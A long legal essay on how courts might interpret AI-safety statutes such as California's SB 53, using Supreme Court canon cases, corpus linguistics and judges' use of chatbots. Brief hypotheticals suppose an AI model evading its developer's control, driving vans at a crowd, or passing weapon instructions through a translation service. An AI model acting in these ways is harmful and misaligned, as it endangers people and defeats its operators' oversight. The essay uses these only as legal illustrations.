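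The Court also objected that Duguid's reading would cover almost every mobile phone, because almost all of them can store and dial numbers. Duguid answered that an ordinary phone needs a human to operate it. Sotomayor replied that every device needs some human intervention, and she declined to make judges decide "how much automation is too much". Duguid also warned that number generators were going out of date and that the Court's reading would leave new equipment uncovered. Sotomayor answered that only Congress could update its definition.

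Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result but thought the majority had relied too heavily on the canon. He offered sentences that don't follow it, such as "On Saturday, he relaxes and exercises vigorously", and called the strength of any canon an empirical question. Crews (2021), in *The So-Called Series-Qualifier Canon*, agrees with Alito. An experiment by the legal scholar Martinez gives more support to canons in general. Martinez asked 2,373 lawyers and 4,533 other people to interpret the words at issue in 180 real disputes, each involving two competing canons. About three-quarters of them tended to choose the same reading in a given case, and the court had chosen that reading in four out of five cases.

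### A licence-plate search

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, agreed to look up a licence plate for money in an FBI sting. He had a valid login to the database but was allowed to use it only for police work. Prosecutors charged him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to exceed one's authorised access to a computer and obtain information from it. The Congressional Research Service gives the Act's definition of exceeding authorised access as using such access to obtain or alter information "that the accesser is not entitled so to obtain or alter".

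The government took "so" to refer to the circumstances, and argued that Van Buren was guilty because he was not entitled to look up a plate for a bribe. Van Buren took "so" to refer only to the method, which was using a computer he had permission to use. On that reading, he had not exceeded his access, because he could lawfully reach the same record through the same login.

The Supreme Court agreed with Van Buren by six votes to three in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion started with the word "so" in the statute. Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA* describes how she took the word to refer to the method of obtaining information. The government also argued that any ordinary speaker would say that a sergeant who searches a database in return for a bribe exceeds his authorised access. Barrett answered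 that the computing meaning of "access" mattered because the statute was about computers. That well-established meaning is to enter a system or a part of it, such as a file or a database.

On this view, a user exceeds authorised access by entering a part of the system that is closed to them. Barrett called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". The Act separately forbids accessing a computer without any authorisation, and SCOTUSblog reports that she liked her reading partly because it treated outside hackers and inside users consistently. She added that under the government's reading, employees who read the news on a work computer against company policy would be criminals.

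Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Alito. He wrote that what a person is entitled to do ordinarily depends on the purpose. For example, an employee who may pull the fire alarm when there is a fire may not pull it to delay a meeting.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to anyone who uses a computer, so *Van Buren* shows that a word can take a technical meaning even in a statute that governs the general public. That meaning may still leave important questions open. The majority did not decide whether only technical barriers, such as a password, can put a computer or its files off limits, or whether a contract or workplace policy can too.

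### The bump stock

In October 2017 a gunman in Las Vegas killed 58 people and wounded more than 500 with semiautomatic rifles fitted with bump stocks. A semiautomatic rifle fires one shot for each pull of the trigger. A bump stock lets the rifle slide back and forth, so that the recoil of each shot pulls the trigger away from the shooter's finger and steady forward pressure from the other hand pushes it back into the finger. The rifle can then fire 400 to 800 rounds a minute.

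Federal law largely bans civilians from owning machineguns. It defines a machinegun as a weapon that can fire several shots "automatically" and "by a single function of the trigger", with no need to reload by hand. The federal firearms agency had concluded more than ten times that bump stocks did not meet this definition, but in 2018 it reversed itself and ordered owners to destroy or surrender them. Michael Cargill surrendered two and sued.

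In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Cargill by six votes to three. Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, took the meanings of "function" and "trigger" from general dictionaries and concluded that "function of the trigger" means the way a trigger activates the firing mechanism. He then used six diagrams and a link to an animation to explain how the inside of a rifle works. He reasoned that because the trigger must reset before every shot, each shot needs a new function of the trigger, with or without a bump stock.

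Thomas added that the rifle would not fire "automatically" in any case, because the shooter must keep pushing forward with the other hand. He compared it with the Ithaca Model 37, a shotgun that fires repeatedly if the user holds down the trigger and works the pump. The agency accepted that this gun does not fire automatically. Thomas wrote that a semiautomatic rifle is automatic "in the general sense" because it ejects the empty cartridge and loads a new one by itself. But under the definition, a single function of the trigger must be enough to produce several shots.

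Sotomayor, dissenting with two other justices, quoted the same 1933 dictionary definitions and reached the opposite result. She read "function of the trigger" to mean the act by which a person starts the gun firing. She had good historical evidence. The phrase came from the president of the National Rifle Association, who proposed it to Congress in 1934 and used "a single pull of the trigger" to mean the same thing. Cargill's lawyer could not cite any evidence from the period for the mechanical reading.

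Alito joined the majority but wrote that the Congress of 1934 would have seen no material difference between a machinegun and a rifle with a bump stock. He thought the text was too clear to allow any other result. *Why the Supreme Court's Decision in Garland v. Cargill Regarding Rifle Bump Stocks Is Off Target* (Justia Verdict, 2024) questions whether the text was clear at all. That doubt is reasonable, since both sides started from the same dictionary definitions.

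### Grammar or machinery

The justices turned to grammar when the dispute was about how words fit together. *Duguid* depended on which verbs a phrase modified, and the term "telephone number" needed no technical explanation. In *Cargill*, the definition named a machine part and what it does, so the majority had to look at how the part works. In *Van Buren*, the Court had to consider both the grammar of "so" and the meaning of "access" in computing.

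A judge can also give a word its ordinary meaning and still need an expert to apply it. Neither side in *Cargill* treated "function of the trigger" as an engineers' term of art. They disagreed about whether the phrase referred to what happens inside the gun or to what the shooter does, and dictionaries could not resolve that. A court that gave "evading the control" in California's SB 53 its ordinary meaning would likewise need engineers to explain what the model did and what its operators could still have done.

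The series-qualifier canon also supports applying "arising from a single incident" in SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk" to the casualties as well as the property damage. The support is weaker than in *Duguid* because SB 53 has no comma before the phrase and its list is less cohesive. Alito's approach of asking what makes sense leads to the same result, since otherwise a developer might have to add up unrelated deaths over many years.

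### What lay readers expect

The fair-notice argument for ordinary meaning assumes that the public expects laws to use words in their everyday sense. *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People* (Tobia, Slocum and Nourse, 2023) tested that assumption in five studies with a total of 4,365 American participants.

The first study found that lay people think legal experts know better what the words of a law mean, and that they would accept an expert's interpretation. The second found that people also defer to experts about technical meanings, and the third that people may defer even though they are competent to interpret the words themselves. The fourth directly tested the presumption of ordinary meaning, and the results depended on whether a term appeared in a law or elsewhere and whether it was an everyday or legal term. The fifth looked at how ordinary people learn about the law. Overall, participants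 regularly took words in a law to have technical legal meanings.

Judges do much the same. Tobia and colleagues also examined more than 500 Supreme Court opinions that cite a legal dictionary and found that justices regularly used technical definitions as evidence of what they called ordinary meaning.

The findings weaken the argument that only ordinary meaning is fair to the public. But a person who would defer to a lawyer about "tribunal" may not know what the lawyer would answer, so deference is a poor substitute for notice. The article's main conclusion also concerns technical legal terms, so it gives much less reason to think that people expect "autonomy" in a statute to mean what it means in a robotics laboratory.

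Some legal theorists would give ordinary readers less importance. *The Role of Pragmatics in Legal Norm Representation* (2015) quotes the philosopher Andrei Marmor, who thinks that legislatures mostly address their laws to judges, lawyers and agencies. But most judges who put the text first use legal meaning only if a statute contains legal terms and addresses a legal audience, according to Neibart's *Lawyer's Meaning is Lawful Meaning*, which challenges that view.

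### Applying the test to AI laws

Much about SB 53 favours technical meanings. Its subject is highly specialised, its main duties fall on a few frontier developers with large technical and legal staffs, and its special whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to manage safety risks. But it is much less certain that experts have a settled meaning for each term, and this varies from word to word.

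| Words in SB 53 | Settled expert sense? | Likely reading | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Floating-point operations" | Yes, in computing | Technical | Very firm |
| "Fine-tuning", "reinforcement learning" | Yes, in machine learning, with some unclear edges | Technical | Very firm |
| "Assault", "extortion" | Yes, in criminal law | Legal | Very firm |
| "Serious injury" | Several in law, none of them clearly right here | Ordinary, with legal definitions as evidence | Moderate |
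| "Autonomy" | No | Ordinary, in context | Fairly firm |
| "Loss of control" | Disputed | Ordinary, with expert evidence on the facts | Moderate |

The legal terms are easy to overlook because they look like everyday words. Suppose an unsupervised model drives a fleet of vans at a crowd. The vans miss, but 60 people suffer serious injuries in the rush to escape. Under SB 53, the test is whether the conduct would be "the crime of" assault if a human had committed it, so a court would almost certainly use the California Penal Code's definition, which is an unlawful attempt, with the present ability, to injure someone violently. That definition doesn't require contact, although many people would hesitate to call this an assault because the vans touched nobody.

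"Serious injury" is harder because California law offers more than one technical meaning. For the crime of battery, the Penal Code counts a bone fracture as a "serious bodily injury". The state's workplace-safety law defines "serious injury or illness" mainly by whether the worker needs a hospital stay, though some injuries, such as the loss of an eye, count without one. The 51 workers with broken wrists would probably meet the first definition but not the second. SB 53 refers to neither definition, so a court would probably treat both as evidence of what the term means without being bound by either.

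SB 53's definition of an AI model covers systems that vary in their level of "autonomy." A developer that wanted a technical reading of that word would have to specify which field's meaning it had in mind. Engineers who test AI agents often measure autonomy by the length of the tasks a model can finish without help. In robotics, it can mean the ability and authority to make decisions independently. SAE International, whose scale of driving automation is the car industry's standard, advises engineers not to use "autonomous," partly because people use it in conflicting ways. In *Corning*, by contrast, the industry's grading systems consistently used "working conditions" to mean surroundings and hazards.

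A developer might rightly reply that only frontier developers' usage counts, just as only merchants' usage counted in *Nix*, but it would still need to show that those companies agreed on what the term meant. Courts usually give statutory words the meaning they had at enactment, which for SB 53 was September 2025, so a definition that the industry adopted in 2027 would be weak evidence of what California's legislators meant.

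Evidence from before enactment could be much stronger, but it might not help the company that produced it. If a developer told legislators in 2025 what engineers meant by a term, and the legislators then wrote that term into the bill, a court could hold the developer to its own explanation, as the Supreme Court did with Corning.

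## What corpus linguistics can show about a risk term

A party who wants a technical meaning must show that experts share one, and a party who relies on ordinary meaning may need evidence too. Judges have usually determined ordinary meaning from dictionaries, canons and their own sense of the language. Since 2011 a few have also used corpus linguistics, which studies word use by searching and coding large collections of real text (corpora).

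Corpus linguistics suits ambiguous words better than vague ones. Thomas Lee and Stephen Mouritsen, its leading advocates in American law, propose it in *The Corpus and the Critics* mainly for choosing between two senses of a word. But many risk terms are vague. A corpus search can show whether people who write about "loss of control" usually mean cars or computers, but it can't show how long a model must ignore its operators before they have lost control of it.

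### From a question to a count

A careful study of a statutory word has seven steps:

1. Frame the question. The researcher writes down the competing senses before looking at any text.
2. Choose a corpus. A general one, such as the Corpus of Contemporary American English, holds about a billion words from newspapers, fiction, broadcasts and similar sources. A legal corpus might hold judicial opinions, and a technical one research papers. For California's SB 53, the texts should date from before September 2025, when the law was enacted.
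3. Search for the word and record the exact query.
4. Draw a random sample of the results, each with enough surrounding text to make sense of it.
5. Have two people code every line separately, using written instructions. They need an "unclear" category, and they should not know which answer helps which party.
6. Measure how far the coders agree, then settle their disagreements.
7. Report the query, the lines, the instructions and the counts with a margin of error.

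Corpora differ in size, so researchers compare frequencies per million words:

frequency per million = (occurrences ÷ words in the corpus) × 1,000,000

If "autonomy" occurred 1,800 times in a corpus of 100 million words, its frequency would be 18 per million. (These numbers, like all those in the worked example below, are invented.)

Researchers also look at collocates, the words that tend to appear near the search term. A common measure is mutual information, which compares the number of times two words occur together (O) with the number expected by chance (E):

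mutual information = log₂(O ÷ E), where E = (a × b × w) ÷ N

Here a and b are the frequencies of the two words, w is the number of neighbouring positions searched, and N is the size of the corpus. Suppose "regional" occurs 5,000 times in the same corpus, and the researcher searches four words on either side of "autonomy". The two words would be expected to occur together 0.72 times by chance. If they occur together 46 times, the score is about 6, which means they occur together about 64 times as often as expected. The measure exaggerates rare pairs, because a single coincidence can score as high, so researchers usually ignore pairs below a minimum count.

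### "Autonomy" in 200 lines

Suppose two coders each sort 200 lines containing "autonomy" from the general corpus into three senses: self-government (of a region or a university, for instance), personal freedom, and machines acting without people. They agree on 174 lines, or 87 percent.

Some of that agreement would occur even if they guessed. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

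The first coder puts 104 lines under self-government, 72 under personal freedom and 24 under machines. The second puts 100, 78 and 22. To find chance agreement, the researcher multiplies the two coders' shares for each sense and adds the results, which gives 0.41. Kappa is therefore (0.87 − 0.41) ÷ (1 − 0.41), or about 0.78. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, and many researchers would accept 0.78.

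After discussing the other 26 lines, the coders settle on 22 lines about machines, or 11 percent. A sample only estimates the share in the whole corpus. The usual 95 percent confidence interval for a share p in a sample of n lines is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

That gives a range of about 7 to 15 percent. The coders then repeat the exercise with 200 lines from papers on robotics and AI.

| Sense of "autonomy" (invented counts) | General corpus | Technical corpus |
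|---|---|---|
| Self-government | 102 (51%) | 6 (3%) |
| Personal freedom | 76 (38%) | 34 (17%) |
| Machines acting without people | 22 (11%) | 160 (80%) |

The rarest sense of "autonomy" in one corpus is by far the most common in the other, so a lawyer who reported only the first column could argue that the word ordinarily has nothing to do with machines. SB 53 uses it to describe AI models, and readers would know from that context that it doesn't mean regional self-government, whatever the percentages.

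A more useful search would keep only the lines about machines. The coders could then sort those lines by how much human involvement the writers had in mind, separating systems that nobody supervises from systems that a person monitors and can stop. If writers in both corpora regularly called the monitored systems "autonomous," a developer could hardly argue that the word excludes any human involvement.

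No court or scholar appears to have published a coded count of "autonomy", "systemic risk" or "catastrophic" to help interpret an AI statute. The nearest published evidence is that "autonomous" is one of the words that most often appear near "vehicle" in a large corpus of online news. This suggests that newspaper readers knew the machine sense of the word years before SB 53.

### What the method has changed in court

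In most of the American cases so far, the corpus evidence supported a result the court would have reached anyway. Andy Rasabout fired twelve shots at a house in Utah, and a jury convicted him of twelve counts of unlawfully discharging a firearm. He argued that he had committed only one crime. In *State v. Rasabout* (2015), the Utah Supreme Court upheld all twelve convictions by conventional methods. Justice Lee agreed with the result but added a corpus search showing that writers mostly use "discharge" with a gun to mean firing a single shot. His colleagues did not join that part of his opinion, partly because he had done the research himself without hearing from the parties.

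The evidence had a larger role in *People v. Harris* (Michigan, 2016). Detroit police officers had lied to internal investigators about an assault by one of them. A state statute barred prosecutors from using an officer's "involuntary statement", defined as "information" the officer gave under threat of losing the job. The court had to decide whether a lie is information. The majority found that writers often attach words such as "false" or "inaccurate" to "information", concluded that the word covers both truth and lies, and threw out the obstruction charges. Justice Stephen Markman searched the same corpus and reached the opposite conclusion. He thought the relevant uses were those in which "information" appears without such a modifier, where it nearly always means something true. Lee and Mouritsen's *Judging Ordinary Meaning* cites both opinions as examples of judges taking the method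 seriously. The case also shows that judges can agree on the data but disagree about which examples answer the legal question.

In *Wilson v. Safelite* (2019), a federal appeals court interpreted the phrase "results in," which SB 53 also uses. A former employee's claim depended on whether his company's pay plan was a pension plan under federal law, which covers a plan that "results in" employees deferring income until they leave. He argued that the phrase covered only plans that require such a deferral, and the court rejected that reading. Judge Amul Thapar, concurring, searched the Corpus of Historical American English and found further support for the majority's conclusion. He called corpus linguistics one important tool among several. Judge Jane Stranch wrote separately to argue against using it.

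If a developer argued that a theft of model weights "results in" an injury only when it makes the injury inevitable, Thapar's evidence would help a court reject the argument. The evidence would help much less with the bank clerk's heart attack, where the dispute is about how indirect a cause can be.

Two other courts relied on such evidence in their main opinions. In *Caesars Entertainment* (2019), another federal appeals court interpreted "previously required" in a dispute about pension contributions. Lee and Mouritsen report that the judges found "previously" most often near "had" (35 percent) and "been" (15 percent), which suggested that something previously required is no longer required. In *State v. Lantis* (2019), the Idaho Supreme Court found that 88.4 percent of the uses of "disturbing the peace" in its search concerned public peace rather than one person's peace of mind. This finding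 supported the court's narrower reading of a criminal statute.

### The mask mandate

The best-known use of corpus linguistics came in *Health Freedom Defense Fund v. Biden* in April 2022. Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida struck down the national mask requirement for public transport. The government had relied on a 1944 statute that let it provide for "sanitation" and "other measures" to stop disease from spreading. Mizelle distinguished two senses of "sanitation", making something clean and keeping it clean, and reasoned that a mask "cleans nothing".

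She searched the historical corpus for uses of "sanitation" and related words such as "sanitary" and "sanitize" from 1930 to 1944. In the 507 results, the words most often referred to active cleaning, and only about 5 percent of results concerned keeping something clean. She treated this as confirmation of what she had inferred from neighbouring words such as "fumigation" and "disinfection" and from the statute's history, so the count probably did not decide the case.

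*Unmasking Textualism* (Gries et al., 2022) repeated the search for the noun alone and found 253 uses. Of these, 118 (47 percent) named a sanitation department, board or similar body. Such bodies often do preventive work as well as cleaning, so those uses don't clearly support either sense. Other uses, such as one listing "sanitation, medicine, education" as needs in East Africa, could fit both senses or a broader one.

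They mainly criticise the first step of the method. One of Mizelle's dictionaries defined sanitation in a single entry as preserving public health, removing or neutralising harmful elements, and applying sanitary science. She split that entry into separate senses and replaced "health" with "cleanliness". The opinion also gave no coding instructions, so nobody can check the 5 percent figure, and it did not consider whether the word had a technical meaning in public health. These are serious faults, and the last would be worse in a case about a specialised subject such as AI.

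Gries and colleagues also argue that the count should not have mattered. The sentence containing "sanitation" grants powers to enforce "such regulations", a phrase that refers back to a broader power in the previous sentence. If they are right about the grammar, the case did not depend on the meaning of "sanitation", and even a perfect study of the word would not have helped decide it. An appeals court later set the judgment aside because the mandate had expired, without deciding who was right.

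### How common a sense has to be

Lee and Mouritsen argue that when judges say what a word ordinarily means, they are making a factual claim about how people use it and should support that claim with evidence. Dictionaries list a word's possible senses but seldom show which one fits a particular sentence, and the losing party cannot examine a judge's intuition. A corpus search can be transparent and repeatable, and it requires the judge to specify whose language counts. A judge who cares most about fair notice would search everyday writing, while one who wants to know what the legislators intended might search legislative debates.

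Critics object that the most common sense of a word doesn't mark the limit of its meaning. Most sentences about vehicles concern cars, yet a horse-drawn carriage is a vehicle too. Lee and Mouritsen reply that they never proposed to count only the most frequent sense, and that a corpus can provide evidence about rarer ones. That is a fair answer, but judges still have no rule for deciding when a sense is too rare to count. In *Muscarello v. United States* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether a drug dealer "carries" a gun that he keeps in his truck's glove compartment. It sampled newspaper sentences and estimated that perhaps a third used the word that way, which was enough. In the mask case, 5 percent was too little, and nobody has justified a line between the two figures.

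Kevin Tobia, a law professor at Georgetown, tested what happens when people rely on corpus evidence alone. He took the kind of data that Lee and Mouritsen had used for "vehicle" and replaced the word with an invented one, "ailac". One group saw the common collocates and sample sentences, then decided whether a bus, a bicycle and other things were ailacs. A second group did the same with a dictionary definition. A third group said whether each thing was a vehicle, and Tobia used its answers as the measure of ordinary meaning.

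In one of his experiments, participants including 96 American judges, 232 law students and 201 members of the public considered 25 objects, and legal training made little difference to their answers. All the judges in the third group said that a bus was a vehicle, but only 68 percent of those with corpus data called it an ailac. For an aeroplane, 81 percent of the judges with corpus data gave the answer that most judges in the third group rejected.

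Tobia concluded that someone who relied on a corpus or a dictionary alone would typically be wrong 20 to 35 percent of the time, and 80 to 100 percent of the time on the hardest examples. The typical range somewhat understates the error from corpora. When he tested ten different words on 2,835 people, the average error with corpus data was 39 to 42 percent, depending on how many people had to accept an object before he counted it as within the word's ordinary meaning. It fell to 25 percent only on a more lenient measure.

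Corpus users erred by accepting only typical examples, while dictionary users erred by accepting too much, including roller skates and baby carriers. In an SB 53 case, a developer would therefore have reason to offer corpus evidence for a narrow reading of a word such as "control", and the Attorney General would have reason to offer dictionary definitions for a broad one.

Lee and Mouritsen reply that there is no special reason to treat a survey as the true measure of ordinary meaning, and that Tobia's design removed context any competent researcher would use. The second point is strong, because a judge would know which statutory word she was interpreting, and a ban on "cars, trucks and other vehicles" contains clues that a bare list of objects does not. Tobia offered the error rates only as estimates for a person who uses one tool in isolation. His results are still a good reason to distrust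 an argument that a reading is wrong because it is rare in the corpus.

### New phrases, coders and defined terms

That argument is especially weak for new technology. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, noted that neither "airplane" nor "bicycle" was among the 50 leading collocates of "vehicle", and raised the question of whether a possible use that never appears can be ordinary. A use may be absent only because people had little reason to write about it. Few people wrote about AI agents escaping a company's control before such agents existed. The sample may also be too small, since a sense that appears in none of 200 sampled lines could still have a true share as high as about 1.5 percent.

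"Loss of control" is common in general English, but mostly in contexts other than AI. One sample sentence in the published research on "vehicle", for example, is about a driver who lost control on a wet road. A search limited to AI might find very few lines. If it found 12, divided equally between two senses, the 95 percent interval for each would run from 22 to 78 percent, too wide to show which sense is more common. A researcher could assemble a larger technical corpus from AI papers and companies' safety reports. But a developer that relied on it would be offering its own documents as evidence of what the law requires of it, and a court would want to know who chose the documents.

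Coders can also influence the result through the categories they use and the lines they exclude, as happened with "sanitation". Supporters of the method reply that a judge's intuition involves the same choices and hides them. The criticism of the mask decision partly supports them, since other scholars could repeat the search only because Mizelle had named the corpus and the dates. Adversarial briefing would also help. In *Wright v. Spaulding* (2019), a federal appeals court asked both sides to submit corpus research on a constitutional question, but then said the method was not the most helpful tool in that case.

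Corpus evidence may not help with a term that the statute defines. SB 53 sets a threshold of more than 50 people, for example, and common usage of "catastrophic" cannot lower it. Corpus evidence is more useful for undefined words inside a definition, which is how the Michigan judges used it in *Harris*. In SB 53 those words include "serious injury" and "materially contribute". A researcher could sample news reports and legal opinions that mention serious injuries and record what happened to each victim. If the injuries regularly included simple fractures, the state would have better evidence for counting the warehouse workers' broken wrists. If they seldom did, the developer would have some support, but the court would still need to ask whether the phrase excludes fractures or reporters just prefer to write about worse injuries.

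### Do judges follow the ordinary reader?

Evidence about ordinary meaning does little to predict decisions if judges only pretend to look for it. Scholars have long suspected that judges choose the result they want and then cite whichever canon supports it. *Traditional and Computational Canons* (Martínez 2025) tested this suspicion with 180 real disputes, using the large experiment on lawyers and the public that also bears on Justice Alito's view of canons.

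In 140 of the disputes, the judge had relied on one canon when another supported the opposite reading. The other 40 involved dictionaries, precedent or the judge's own reading of the text. Each participant read eight short problems. One described a Virginia law that made it unlawful to let any "horse, mule, cattle, hog, sheep, or goat" run loose, and asked whether the law covered a turkey. Participants gave their own answers, rated their confidence and predicted others' answers. The lawyers could win up to $1,000 for accurate predictions.

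The courts chose the answer most of the public preferred in 139 of the 180 cases, and the one most lawyers preferred in 143. A judge who ignored the text and followed unrelated preferences would have matched readers only about half the time. Martínez also compared the courts with people trying to guess the majority view. Where the lawyers had a clear favourite, courts picked it 86 percent of the time, while individual lawyers guessed it correctly 78 percent of the time. He found no sign that judges' politics explained the remaining errors.

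This is good evidence against the strongest form of the suspicion, but it doesn't prove sincerity. All 180 judges said they were following the plain meaning, and a judge who disliked the plain meaning might have avoided invoking it. Martínez checked for this by comparing his cases with 2,000 others and found no significant difference in how politically charged they were. Judges might also decide by instinct and cite the canon afterwards, but he leaves that possibility for later work.

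The averages combine canons with very different levels of agreement. Ninety-four percent of lawyers agreed with courts that had insisted on the difference between "may" and "shall", but only 45 percent agreed with courts that had limited a general phrase to things like those listed before it. A prediction about SB 1047's catch-all would therefore have been unusually shaky if it relied on the second canon.

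### Asking a chatbot

Some judges have begun to ask language models what words mean. James Snell, a landscaper in Alabama, installed a trampoline at ground level in a client's garden. A child was hurt on it, and Snell's insurer refused to defend him because his policy covered only landscaping. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled for the insurer on another ground, because Snell had stated in his application that he did no work on playground equipment. Judge Kevin Newsom agreed, and described asking ChatGPT whether installing such a trampoline was landscaping. ChatGPT's answer was yes. He suggested that models trained on vast amounts of everyday text might help judges find the ordinary meaning of words.

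Judge Newsom went further in *United States v. Deleon* (2024). Joseph Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier during a robbery, and sentencing rules called for a longer sentence if a victim was "physically restrained". Precedent had already settled that the rule applied. Newsom asked three chatbots ten times each what the phrase meant, and most of the answers involved bodily force or a device that confines someone. He thought models could be especially useful for interpreting multi-word phrases, which dictionaries seldom define. "Loss of control" and "meaningful human oversight" are phrases of that kind.

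In *Ross v. United States* (2025), a judge used a chatbot on a question of fact rather than the meaning of a word. The District of Columbia Court of Appeals overturned the conviction of a woman who had left her dog in a parked car on a hot day, because prosecutors had not proved that the dog suffered. Judge Joshua Deahl dissented and cited an answer from ChatGPT as a sign that the danger was common knowledge. The majority did not accept the chatbot's answer as a substitute for evidence. A court should be at least as cautious about asking a chatbot whether a particular AI system could have caused mass casualties.

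Chatbots did not change the outcome in any of these three cases. Whether they should have more influence depends partly on how well they predict human readers. Martínez gave several models the same 180 disputes. GPT-4 matched the public's majority answer in 140 and o3 matched the lawyers' in 140, about as often as the courts did. On disputes with a clear favourite, GPT-4 predicted the public's choice 79 percent of the time, while members of the public did so 67 percent of the time and lawyers 56 percent. These models are now well out of date, so current ones may do better.

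The models also gave consistent answers. Martínez asked one model each question 100 times at nine randomness settings, and even at the most random setting it repeated its usual answer more than 95 percent of the time. But the people he surveyed split about three to one on an average question. A judge who gets the same answer from a chatbot ten times has therefore learned almost nothing about how far people agree. Asking the model to estimate what share of readers would say yes worked much better, and so did showing it examples of how people had answered similar questions.

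Repeating a question also doesn't show whether the answer would change if the judge had worded it differently. In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) found that very slight changes in wording could produce opposite answers about ordinary meaning. A judge might make such a change without noticing, or a lawyer could make it on purpose. The paper also points out that companies don't design chatbots to make accurate statements about ordinary language, and it concludes that judges should not directly ask a chatbot what a legal text means.

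Asking a chatbot what a term means raises two further problems when the statute regulates AI. SB 53 covers companies that make the leading chatbots, so a judge who asked one of those chatbots about "loss of control" would be consulting a possible defendant's product. Also, the court needs the phrase's meaning at enactment in September 2025, and a model trained after that date may have learned from later lawsuits and news reports that use it more loosely. An older model with openly available weights would reduce both problems.

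A safer use of a language model is to look for arguments the parties have missed. Waldon and colleagues recommend treating a model as a partner in debate, trying several models and prompts, recording the settings and checking every specific claim. In *Extraordinary Meaning*, Miller (2025) proposes generating many answers and sorting them into categories to reveal aspects of a question the judge had not considered. For "evading the control" of a developer, a model might produce the argument that evasion implies concealment, or that a system can evade control only if somebody is trying to exercise it. The judge could then ask both sides to address those readings and test them against real sentences from a corpus.

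## Critical harm and catastrophic risk

Most disputes over "catastrophic risk" will be about the words in its definition, such as "material" and "single incident". For some of those words, earlier cases will help judges more than a dictionary, a corpus or a chatbot could.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the RAISE Act as first signed, each defined the earlier term, "critical harm". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses "catastrophic risk" instead, and the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) copied that bill's wording.

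| | SB 1047 | First RAISE Act | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the term names | A harm | A harm | A "foreseeable and material risk" of harm |
| People | "Mass casualties", with no number | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | More than 50 dead or seriously injured |
| Money | At least $500 million of damage | At least $1 billion of damages to "rights in money or property" | More than $1 billion of property damage or loss |
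| Causal link | "Caused or materially enabled" | "Caused or materially enabled" | "Materially contribute" |
| Number of events | Includes a "series of cyberattacks" | No stated limit | "A single incident" |
| Unlisted harms | Included if comparably severe | Not included | Not included |

### From a harm to a prediction

A judge can decide whether a critical harm has occurred by counting an event's casualties. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act also required predictions, because they prohibited releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, but the prediction was part of the duty, not of the definition of critical harm. SB 53 makes prediction part of the definition of catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk can therefore exist before anyone has suffered harm, and an unforeseeable disaster can happen without one.

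The parties to an SB 53 case will therefore argue mainly about what the developer's tests, forecasts and internal warnings showed when it published its assessment. A court would probably judge the risk as of that date. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Securities Misrepresentations or Omissions Materiality*, jurors in securities cases decide materiality from the circumstances at the time of the statement. A later disaster would be evidence, but not proof, that the risk had existed.

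The change from "unreasonable" to "material" also narrows a developer's defenses. A developer accused of creating an "unreasonable" risk could argue that its precautions were good and that the model's benefits justified the remaining risk. When the question is whether the risk is "material", precautions help only to the extent that they reduce the risk, and benefits are irrelevant.

The new wording also makes it unclear which harms developers must report. SB 53 counts harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" as a critical safety incident. Suppose a developer knows that its model could help someone release nerve gas in a stadium, and a release then kills 12 people. The state would argue that the risk had materialised, since this part of the Act sets no minimum number of victims. The developer would reply that the catastrophic risk was a risk of more than 50 casualties, and that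 this did not happen. The developer's reading better fits the ordinary meaning of "materialise", but the state would still have a fair chance because the Act directs courts to construe it liberally and its findings emphasise prompt warning of emerging dangers.

### "Other grave harms"

SB 1047's list of critical harms ended with other "grave harms to public safety and security" comparable in severity to the listed ones. A court would have applied this catch-all to only some of the harms that people call grave. If a model's mistake disabled a city's water treatment and 300 people died, that would be a harm to public safety as severe as the mass casualties on the list. If many false news stories swung an election, that would also be grave, but it would be hard to call it a harm to public safety or to compare it with mass casualties.

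The canon that limits a general phrase to things of the same kind as those listed before it would probably not have narrowed the phrase further. A developer could have argued that an innocent malfunction did not belong with the listed harms, which all involved weapons, cyberattacks or conduct that would be a crime. But the drafters had specified similarity in severity, so a court had little reason to require another kind.

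SB 53 has no catch-all, so developers know in advance which kinds of conduct count, but its definition leaves out some disasters. If the model at the water plant was following its operators' instructions and nobody had attacked anything, the definition would not cover the 300 deaths.

### "Foreseeable"

A court would very probably read "foreseeable" as negligence law generally does, to cover what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated. This standard falls between the one a developer would prefer, which covers only what it actually expected, and the one the state would prefer, which covers anything an imaginative person could have thought of. The court would very probably also assume that a frontier developer knows what a competent frontier developer would know, so a company could not make a risk unforeseeable by declining to test for it.

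The harm does not have to be likely. The first RAISE Act held developers responsible for harm another person inflicted only if, among other conditions, that person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of the developer's activities. New York repealed that sentence, and the new definition uses only the word "foreseeable".

It is less clear how precisely a developer must have been able to foresee the harm. SB 53's findings list hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as sources of catastrophic risk, so a developer could hardly argue that a biological attack was unforeseeable. It might argue that the particular route was unforeseeable, for example if a model passed instructions through a translation service. A court would probably require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, because a developer has to assess risks before it can know the details.

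John Eden, a lawyer at BurgherGray, doubts that developers can do this assessment properly. In *New York's RAISE Act*, he asks how a company can usefully test in a sandbox (a closed test environment) for harms that appear only at scale in the real world. He was criticising the first RAISE Act, whose thresholds were also very high. He argues that harm on that scale emerges from complex interactions between AI systems, their users and real conditions. Testers can find some faults in advance, but they cannot simulate millions of people using a model. He expects "compliance theater", in which companies carefully document tests that predict very little.

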